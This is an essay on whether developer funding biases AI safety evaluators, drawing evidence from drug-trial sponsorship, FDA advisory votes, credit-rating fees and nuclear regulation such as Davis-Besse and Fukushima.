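Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 for those who didn't. A discount for company funding of more than about half a point would be hard to reconcile with these data. Yet when asked directly whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the same psychiatrists gave an average agreement of 8.0 out of 10. They did discount positive results, rating the trial 0.81 points less credible when the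 new drug beat the old one.

The three experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure why their results differ. One plausible reason is that the American doctors saw several funders side by side and knew what the researchers were interested in, whereas the French and Dutch doctors saw one summary and had no reason to think about money. If so, an evaluator that refuses developers' fees would gain more trust from readers who compare evaluators, or who have followed the argument about payment, than from readers who come across a single report. Stating the refusal prominently would also help, since a line at the bottom of a page may do very little.

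Readers' own ties to industry may also affect how credible they find a study. In the Dutch experiment, psychiatrists who had recently had a visit from a drug company representative rated the trial 0.63 points more credible than those who hadn't. The researchers didn't assign these visits at random, so the visits may not be the cause. Officials and journalists who deal with AI developers every week could plausibly read the same evaluation differently from those who don't.

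### What disclosure does to the person disclosing

If developers are going to pay evaluators anyway, the cheapest remedy is to disclose the payment in the report, which lets everyone keep their existing arrangements. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure in some form.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In their experiment, volunteers estimated the value of coins in jars, with help from advisers who could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, which gave them a reason to mislead the volunteers. The experimenters disclosed this incentive to only some of the volunteers whose advisers had it.

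The conflicted advisers exaggerated more when listeners knew about the conflict, and the listeners didn't discount the advice enough. They knew the adviser had a reason to exaggerate, but not how inflated the advice was. The researchers suggest that an adviser who has given fair warning may feel morally free to exaggerate more, which psychologists call moral licensing, or may expect listeners to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

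Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. They aren't reassured, because they think disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is fair, because sincere misjudgment is harder to spot than a lie, and much of the bias in paid auditing is probably sincere.

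Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another experiment with jars of coins, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion offers little reassurance about AI, because competition restrains an adviser when the person relying on the advice can go elsewhere. The public relies on AI evaluations, but the developer is the one who can switch evaluators.

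The exaggeration probably would not carry over fully to AI evaluators. An adviser in a laboratory experiment gives a number to one stranger, whereas an evaluator publishes a report that rivals and journalists can pick apart, and must face the same readers when the next model comes out. Disclosing a fee seems unlikely to make an evaluator hide a dangerous result. It might more plausibly lead staff to feel that they have dealt with the problem and stop looking for the fee's effects on their work.

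The listeners' mistake seems more likely to carry over. Readers who learn that the developer paid know that the evaluator may have suppressed something, but they can't work out how much. METR's disclosure of its in-kind support is candid, but readers can't use it to correct for any bias either. Disclosure is still worth having, since nobody can investigate a conflict they don't know about, but it is a poor substitute for removing the conflict or checking the work.

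### Experiments on AI evaluators

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. That is encouraging for outside evaluators in general, but respondents could have understood "independent" in many ways, not only in terms of funding.

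Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was that somebody monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 48 per cent gave the full 10. They agreed much less on whom to trust with managing and operating such systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among the named options, partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business did best, ahead of private firms or the American government alone. People seem to like arrangements in which no one party is in charge, so they may also favour pooled funding for evaluators. This is only weak evidence, though, because the question was about running AI systems rather than testing them.

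Elections provide a closer comparison, because officials audit the count partly to persuade the losing side. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, described different audits to 2,000 Americans. Who conducted the audit, and how, affected people's confidence much more than what it found, unless it found exceptionally large errors. If people judge AI evaluations the same way, an evaluator's independence could add more to its credibility than any particular result, and people might trust a badly run evaluation because the right sort of organisation carried it out.

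Nobody seems to have run the obvious and cheap experiment of showing people the same evaluation of an AI model and varying only who paid for it. The French and Dutch trials suggest giving each reader a single report and not telling them the study's purpose. Participants should include the general public as well as officials, insurers and business customers, who are the readers most likely to act on what an evaluator says.

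Testing accuracy would be harder but possible. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman for keeping monitors honest by secretly changing what they monitor and seeing whether they report it. Researchers could train known faults into some AI models and assign evaluators at random, some paid by the developer and some from elsewhere, with the same access and budget. If the evaluators also had to log each problem privately as they found it, the researchers could compare the logs with the final reports to learn how many faults each group had missed and how many it had found but left out.

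## Statistical comparisons: drug trials, drug regulators and credit ratings

Experiments like the one in Gujarat are rare. Most of the evidence on whether funding affects findings comes from a cruder method, sorting existing work by who paid for it and comparing the results. Medicine has by far the most evidence of this kind, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. But funders aren't assigned to trials at random, so a difference between company-funded trials and others may have some cause besides the money.

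### Drug trials

The most thorough comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh's team collected 75 papers that compared the results of drug or medical device studies by sponsor. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

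Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to favour it in their written conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored trials did. The gap is substantial, but even if sponsorship caused all of it, 50 of those 64 trials would have favoured the drug anyway.

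The team found only four papers on side effects to combine, and the margin of error (0.64 to 2.93) is so wide that the result is nearly useless. This gap matters for AI because an evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour is more like a researcher looking for side effects than one testing whether a drug works.

Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on the standard checks Cochrane's reviewers use to judge a trial. These cover whether patients were assigned to treatments properly at random, whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting what, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out planned outcomes. Company studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better at concealing from people who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the checks could not explain the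 companies' more favourable results.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the review itself grades the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

A company can influence a trial's results through its design. Lundh, discussing an earlier version of the review with ScienceNordic, gave the example of testing a new drug against an older one that is no longer the standard treatment, or against a rival drug at a low dose. Such a trial may be carried out flawlessly and still be of little use to doctors, who want to know whether the new drug beats the best existing treatment at its proper dose. A company can also use too high a dose of the rival drug, which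 makes its own drug's side effects look milder by comparison.

The choice of what to report matters too. A report in NEJM on a trial of the painkiller Vioxx left out three patients' heart attacks. Tens of millions of people were taking the drug, and the extra risk probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company studies and others on the standard check for missing outcomes, but an assessor with only the published report could easily miss an omission like the one in the Vioxx report.

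Selective publication can produce a gap between company and independent results even if every published trial is perfect. Suppose a company and a group of independent researchers each run 100 trials, and 50 in each set favour the drug. The independent researchers publish everything. The company publishes its 50 favourable trials and 29 of the others. Its published record is 63 per cent favourable (50/79), 1.27 times the independent researchers' 50 per cent. In an earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003) named publication bias and badly chosen comparison drugs as possible explanations for the pattern.

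### Why the gap is not proof of bias

Large trials are expensive, so companies tend to pay for those likely to succeed and usually drop drugs that did badly in early tests. Independent researchers may be more willing to test a drug that is less likely to work. They also often have less money and fewer patients, and a small trial can easily miss the benefit of a drug that works. Any of these differences would give company trials more favorable results, even if nobody had biased them.

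Independent trials can't be assumed to be correct either. A ratio of 1.27 could also arise if the company trials were accurate and the independent ones underestimated the drugs' benefits.

Two findings are hard to explain without bias, though. In company-sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Better drugs can't explain that, because the comparison is between each study's conclusions and its own data. And in head-to-head trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, the drug that comes out ahead tends to be the sponsor's, whichever company that is. Two drugs can't each be better than the other, so something besides their merits must be affecting the results. Some of the gap that Lundh and colleagues measured is therefore probably bias, but nobody knows how much.

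Adding other funders may slightly reduce a trial's bias towards its company sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with company money. Of those that companies funded alone, 92 per cent favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. This gap may exist because companies choose to fund their most promising trials alone, and favourable trials are probably more likely to become prominent. Trials whose full protocol, or plan, was available favoured the sponsor about as often as the rest (90 per cent against 84, a difference that could be chance), which makes sense if the plan itself already favours the sponsor.

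### Experts who vote on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before deciding whether a company may sell it. Some of these experts have worked for the company or own shares in it. Members of a committee vote on the same drug after seeing the same evidence, so comparing their votes avoids some of the problems with comparing trials.

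*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in favour of a drug's sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to that sponsor as for members with no ties, and almost five times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable difference in voting from members with no ties. *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (New York Times, 2014) converted the odds into probabilities. The average member had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, rising to 63 per cent with ties only to the sponsor and 84 per cent with a seat on its advisory board.

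The main figures in Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) are too imprecise to show whether ties to rival companies cancel out ties to the sponsor. Working back from the published odds and p-values gives a plausible range of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for members with ties to the sponsor alone, and 0.8 to 1.8 for members with ties to both. These ranges overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. The advisory-board figure is even less precise, with a range of about 1.6 to 15. One detail supports the idea that the ties cancel out, which is that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

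Even if ties to rival companies cancel out on these committees, an AI evaluator might not become neutral by working for several developers. A drug company can gain when the FDA rejects a competitor's drug. AI developers also compete, but they all benefit if evaluators routinely set easy tests.

The causation could also run the other way. A company has good reason to invite experts who already like its drug onto its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for the drug without being paid. In that case, refusing developers' money would do little to make an evaluator more accurate, because the bias would come from which experts companies choose.

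Two earlier, smaller studies had found no significant link between ties and votes. A later one concluded that conflicts of interest made little practical difference to the committees' final decisions (reported in Gaffney, 2015, *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*). That is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because typically only about 13 per cent of the people at a meeting had a conflict. Their colleagues could usually outvote them, a check that is missing when an AI evaluator works alone.

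Ties can also be indirect. The committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who rarely take money from drug companies but often help run charities that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38 per cent of meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a representative active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11 per cent of meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Many of these ties were not disclosed at the meetings, and Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether they affected votes. An AI evaluator could be in a similar position if it took no fees from developers but relied on donors who owned shares in one.

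### A regulator that lives on fees

The FDA gets most of its money for reviewing drugs from the companies that make them, and the American nuclear regulator also charges the companies it licenses. Until the early 1990s, the FDA was slow to review drugs and had a backlog of overdue applications, so in 1992 Congress let it charge companies to fund more reviewers. Fees paid for 7 per cent of the drug-review programme in 1993 and 78 per cent in 2024, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). In the 2025 financial year, the agency spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million in taxpayers' money on the programme.

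No single company has much power over the FDA's fee revenue. A company paid about $4.3 million in 2025 to submit an application with clinical data, whatever the FDA decided, and if it disliked the decision it couldn't go to another agency for US approval. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* describes the fees as pooled and "not a fee for service". Four-fifths of the revenue is meant to come from a yearly charge of about $404,000 on each approved product. The agency sets that charge to reach a total that follows from a formula in the law, so approving another drug mostly spreads the same total over more products and does little to raise the agency's revenue.

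The companies do have collective influence over the terms, however, because the FDA negotiates with them every five years over what the fees should pay for. Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that the latest proposal, for 2028 to 2032, came out in August 2026 after more than a year of negotiations and consultations. The FDA says these talks do not cover policy, and it promises to act quickly on applications but not to approve them. Under the current agreement, it aims to act on 90 per cent of standard applications for new drugs within 12 months of receiving them, and on 90 per cent of priority applications within eight.

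Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of drug-review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, while arguing that the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected finding that, of 88 drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of drugs approved at other times.

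Fifteen per cent of 88 is only about 13 drugs. Reviewers may also take longer over drugs with doubtful evidence, in which case more of the risky ones would reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. But if the deadlines did cause some of these problems, the fees made reviews less accurate by rushing reviewers, who missed things they would have reported, rather than by making them favour companies.

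SecureBio had a similar problem when it got four days to test OpenAI's Astra model. A common fund for AI evaluators would remove the fear of losing a particular client, but evaluators could still run short of time if the developers who paid into it also negotiated the timetable.

### The year S&P changed who paid

The history of credit ratings is closer to an experiment. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

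*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's charged issuers throughout. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but afterwards they rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's.

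Jiang and colleagues found the increase only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or that came from less creditworthy issuers, who had the most to gain from a generous rating. This is the strongest evidence in these comparisons that changing who pays can change a judgment, because the agency and the type of work stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that S&P's higher ratings after 1974 were wrong. Their benchmark was Moody's, which issuers were already paying, and S&P could have been too strict before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) takes roughly this view. It reports that after agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. On this reading, the higher ratings reflected better information. That would fit the example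 of the paid evaluator with deep access, whose clean reports were worth more than those of an unpaid evaluator who saw little.

Both studies could be right, because an agency could rate many bonds a little too generously and still get better at telling which ones were riskier than others. Whether the generosity matters depends on how people use the ratings. It might not mislead an investor comparing two bonds, but an investor who may only buy bonds above a certain grade could end up with some that should have fallen below it. AI developers' safety policies often use a similar threshold. They call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of danger, so a slightly generous evaluation could leave a model that has just reached that level without them.

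### Is suspicion of money a bias too?

In 2015 the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum published three essays in NEJM arguing that the debate about industry money had become too emotional. In *Reconnecting the Dots*, Rosenbaum (2015) accepted that some dealings between doctors and companies compromise science but said others have brought great benefits. She wanted people to examine their reactions and replace outrage with rational assessment. The Incidental Economist's *My moral struggles with journal article meta data* quotes her concern that moral intuitions can stop people from weighing trade-offs.

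Tiredness, hunger, memories of a patient who died, ambition and ideology also impair doctors' judgment. In her second essay, *Understanding Bias*, Rosenbaum (2015) observed that researchers can't randomly assign some doctors to be motivated by tenure and others by ideology, so separating these effects is nearly impossible. Thompson noted that money is easier to count, but that doesn't mean it does the most damage.

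The essays drew some very harsh replies, including one from two former editors-in-chief of the journal. The Incidental Economist's *Conflicts of interest, the NEJM, and where we go next* was friendlier. Its author sympathised with many of Rosenbaum's arguments but thought science needed more transparency. As he noted in a longer response in The New Republic, she made no specific recommendation about how to handle conflicts of interest, so her argument is hard to turn into a policy.

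Much evidence also suggests that professionals are poor judges of how money affects them. The New York Times described a survey in which more than 60 per cent of trainee doctors said that gifts could not influence them, but only 16 per cent thought the same of other trainees. Another study followed doctors who had gone to drug companies' all-expenses-paid symposia. Of those interviewed, 85 per cent said that such invitations would not affect their prescribing, yet their prescriptions of the companies' drugs nearly tripled afterwards. Some of them may have learned something useful at the symposia, but an evaluator's sincere assurance that a fee makes no difference is still weak evidence.

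Rosenbaum is right that suspicion can do harm. The American doctors in Kesselheim's experiment who marked down rigorous trials because a company had funded them may have been discarding good evidence. Readers could make the same mistake with a careful AI evaluation funded by a developer. But other biases are a poor reason to accept a financial one, since an evaluator that takes a fee still has its ideology. Her argument is more useful as a warning that an evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be biased.

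### What carries over to AI

The drug and bond cases differ greatly in how much power the assessed company has and in whether anyone can eventually check the assessment.

| | Who can stop the money? | Who chooses the assessor and what the public sees? | Can the company punish the assessor by withholding access? | Is there an agreed way to check the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded drug trial | The company | Usually the company | Yes, it often controls the drug and the data | Often, by counting deaths or heart attacks |
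| FDA drug review | Congress, but no single company | The law makes the FDA the reviewer; the FDA decides when to consult outside experts | No, because a company that withholds data can't get approval | Partly, through safety problems that emerge later |
| Issuer-paid credit rating | The issuer | The issuer | Partly, by keeping private information back | Yes, by whether the borrower defaults |

The FDA's access to evidence is the hardest for an AI evaluator to copy. A drug company needs the agency's approval, so it has to show the agency its evidence. An AI developer can usually release a model without an outside evaluator's agreement, so the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation more than the developer needs the evaluator's report.

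Whoever frames an AI evaluation can influence its result, as in a drug trial. If an evaluator tests whether a new model would help an amateur build a biological weapon by comparing its users with people who have only a search engine, the model may look dangerous. If the comparison is with people using last year's model, the added danger may look small, even though both models could be giving a great deal of help. A developer could also ask for tests in only one language, provide a version of the model with all its safeguards switched on, or allow too little time for the evaluator to find the best way of prompting it. An honest evaluator could run any of these tests perfectly, publish every result and still give a misleading picture of the risk. Refusing the developer's money would not prevent this unless the evaluator could also refuse the developer's terms for the test.

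Public bodies can frame questions badly too. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* notes that the FDA asked its advisers essentially the same question in substantially different words, which may have affected their votes. Between 2010 and 2021, the agency usually followed its advisers, but it consulted them less often over time. When they disagreed, the agency favoured approval more often than the advisers did. It also approved most of the drugs in question without consulting the advisers again after a negative vote. An AI developer that controls when evaluators are invited could similarly ask an evaluator about one version of a model but not the next.

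Medicine's agreed clinical endpoints, the outcomes by which researchers judge a treatment, are much harder to reproduce in AI evaluation. Researchers can, for example, count how many patients in each group died. Such endpoints allowed Lundh and colleagues to combine results from thousands of trials, and they give sceptics a definite result to check. AI evaluators have few outcomes as clear, and none for a model's tendency to deceive or for whether a safeguard will hold up against attackers nobody has thought of yet.

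Some AI findings are hard to classify as favourable or unfavourable to the developer. A drug company wants its drug to work and to have few side effects, but an AI developer may welcome an alarming result that suggests its model is highly capable. Anyone comparing AI evaluations by funder would have to classify each finding before calculating a ratio like Lundh's, and there are still few evaluations to compare. The figure of 1.27 therefore can't be used to estimate how much a developer's money distorts an AI evaluation.

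## Institutional histories: nuclear safety

In the United States, nuclear plant owners pay most of the cost of the government agency that inspects them, and they also pay for a second inspection body that they founded. In Japan before 2011, the nuclear regulator was part of a government ministry. The records of these three bodies don't fit the view that good oversight depends mainly on avoiding the industry's money, since the two American bodies would then have done badly and the Japanese one well. However, three cases are very few, and each has its complications.

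### Fees that a plant can't withhold

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. It must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget for the 2026 financial year, about 84 per cent, from the companies it regulates, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). In 2004, fees already covered about $546 million of a $626 million budget, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

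The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges $337 an hour for particular pieces of work, such as inspecting a plant or reviewing an application. It expects to collect $188.2 million from these charges this year, and the remaining $630.6 million of its fee revenue from yearly fees on licence holders. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the law requires the agency to recover nearly all of it through fees, after some listed exclusions, so the yearly fees have to cover whatever the hourly charges don't. An inspector who goes easy on a plant therefore brings the agency no extra money. The plant's owner can't refuse to pay, choose its inspector or move to a more lenient regulator.

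The fees still create some pressure. Owners who pay for inspections by the hour would like fewer hours. Politicians can also use the fees to hurry the agency. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for fixed deadlines for NRC decisions, enforced by caps on hourly charges. The NRC introduced the caps in 2026 for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, and plans to set the deadlines in a later rule. Those deadlines could rush reviewers, as the FDA's deadlines may have done.

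### Inspectors on site

The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at the plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, and there are about 150 in all. The NRC says they visit the control room every day, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, ask employees about safety concerns, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded.

A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, entitles NRC inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the site's access controls. The plant's owner must also give them an office that the NRC finds acceptable, and the NRC brings its own furniture and communications equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators similar access, but either company could withdraw its promise.

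An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see it the way its staff do. Congress raised this worry soon after the programme began, according to NRC (1999). The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. It also limits how long they can stay at one site. The limit was five years until 1997, then seven, and has been ten since September 2025.

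It isn't clear how much the limit matters. NRC (1997) suggested only that the five-year rule had probably helped to keep inspectors objective, and wanted to balance objectivity against experience. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the latest extension to continued difficulty in filling the posts. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, NRC staff judged that other safeguards would detect an inspector who had lost objectivity. The office also found that the NRC had been using one guidance document that set a firm seven-year limit and another that allowed exceptions. It warned that this inconsistency could damage confidence in the inspectors.

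The Department of Energy does not limit how long its own site representatives can stay at one facility. According to a comparison by NRC staff, most stay at the same facility for their entire career, and the department has no concerns about their objectivity. That is only mildly reassuring, because the department might also have no concerns if its representatives had grown too close to a site.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

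On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of carbon steel, down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst, the cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with great uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

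The corrosion had been going on for at least four years, and NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant the whole time. GAO lists the signs they had seen. The air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but FirstEnergy had to clean them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times. In their reports, NRC inspectors noted rust in the filters and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

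In 2000 a FirstEnergy official apparently showed one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector told GAO that he didn't remember them but wouldn't have thought them significant. He assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company recorded the cleaning as complete but hadn't finished it.

Davis-Besse also kept meeting the NRC's limit of one gallon of unexplained leakage a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak behind the cavity was about 0.025 gallons a minute. From 2000 the NRC graded plants by colour, and Davis-Besse received only green, the best grade, until the cavity was discovered. The agency gave the plant less scrutiny because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and unfilled posts reduced inspection hours further.

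This case would correspond to a low rate of detection in the earlier example of three evaluators. The inspectors had full access, and GAO doesn't describe any of them hiding a problem to please the owner. They didn't know what the rust and acid meant, so they never fully passed the information on to colleagues who might have understood it. Paying the inspectors out of taxes seems unlikely to have helped, but better training might have.

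### The decision to wait

The NRC also let Davis-Besse postpone the inspection that eventually uncovered the cavity, and people still disagree about why. In spring 2001, large cracks turned up in the same kind of tube at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. In August the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

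In mid-September NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were applying, and the agency drafted an order to shut it down. FirstEnergy then offered some precautions and a shutdown by 16 February, and the NRC accepted.

The NRC had estimated the risk of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 per year. It multiplied the chance that a cracked tube would cause a serious loss of cooling water, 1 in 50 per year, by the chance that such an accident would damage the core, 1 in 370. GAO concluded that this estimate understated the risk, and that even the estimated risk was above the level the NRC generally accepts.

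NRC staff also believed that they needed proof of a leak to close the plant for breaking its rules. They could get that proof only by inspecting the reactor, which meant closing it. (The NRC's leadership denied that it had ever demanded absolute proof, and said the draft order rested on other grounds.)

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He replied that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that running the reactor until February posed no significant safety concern. The cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted, and nobody at the agency had known about the cavity.

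Meserve is right that hindsight about the cavity shouldn't decide whether the delay was reasonable. But the NRC kept no record of key meetings and took a year to send FirstEnergy the reasons for its decision, so GAO could neither support nor refute the inspector general's finding. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented the decision earlier.

The inspector general linked the NRC's concern for FirstEnergy's costs to one of the agency's official goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulates. So even if the inspector general was right, the NRC's own fees don't explain the delay. A regulator can go easy on companies because sparing them expense is part of its job. A government that funds an AI evaluator and also wants developers to move fast could put the evaluator in the same position.

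The episode also shows that the power to close plants is useful even if the NRC rarely uses it. By 2004 the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28 years, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. The draft order for Davis-Besse never took effect, but it probably helped close the reactor six weeks before FirstEnergy had planned. After the discovery, the NRC kept the plant shut for two years. The shutdown and the preparations for restarting cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

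### The industry's own inspectors

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. They pay dues to fund it and lend it engineers to help inspect other companies' plants. INPO rates each plant and gives the result to the owner's chief executive but not to the public. A bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums and embarrass its chief executive in front of other chief executives. Ideastream Public Media (2002), an Ohio broadcaster, described INPO as having quasi-regulatory authority granted by the industry itself, which hoped to avoid tighter federal rules.

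The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a clear conflict of interest because it is funded by the utilities it inspects. Yet *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees that draws on well over 100 interviews, describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and presents INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. The publisher's summary calls it a "surprising success of self-regulation".

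The likely explanation, which Rees's title refers to, is that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every owner had a reason to want the others inspected strictly. Federal law strengthens that reason by making all reactor owners contribute to the compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Pooled industry money could therefore make inspectors stricter or more lenient, depending on how much one company's accident would harm the rest.

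However, the NRC inspected the same plants as INPO throughout and could close them, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Rees was also writing eight years before the discovery of corrosion at Davis-Besse that neither body had prevented.

Secrecy may well make INPO's inspections more candid, since engineers can admit mistakes without the public finding out. But it also gives outsiders almost no basis for trusting the inspections. INPO's report on Davis-Besse became public in November 2002 only because someone leaked it. INPO's ratings could be perfectly accurate and still do nothing to reassure people who live near a plant. An AI evaluator that reported only to developers would have the same limitation.

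### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry, which in July 2012 called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could leave the plant without electricity, but the plant was still unprepared in 2011.

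Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was a state body that TEPCO could not hire or dismiss, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen even when the industry pays the regulator no fee. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, described years of collusion before the Fukushima meltdown, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*).

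Japan had been more careful than the United States about the hazard at Davis-Besse. GAO reported in 2004 that Japan had replaced the reactor lids it considered most likely to develop cracked tubes, before anyone had found a crack in them. Japanese oversight would have seemed excellent from that example alone. Similarly, an evaluator's good work on one danger is limited evidence about its work on another.

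### How much a few cases can prove

Fukushima shows that keeping an inspector off the industry's payroll doesn't guarantee honest oversight. The NRC is a weaker counterexample to the idea that industry money always ruins oversight, because its record is mixed. But its inspectors do find problems. One staff member told Nilsen that they had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The staff member was defending the agency's work, but the claim is likely true.

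These cases don't show how often any arrangement fails, because nuclear histories concentrate on the disasters and near misses that lead to inquiries. A captured regulator whose plants were never hit by a large tsunami would get much less attention. There is also no way to test how a tax-funded NRC would have handled Davis-Besse, or how the aftermath of Three Mile Island would have gone without INPO.

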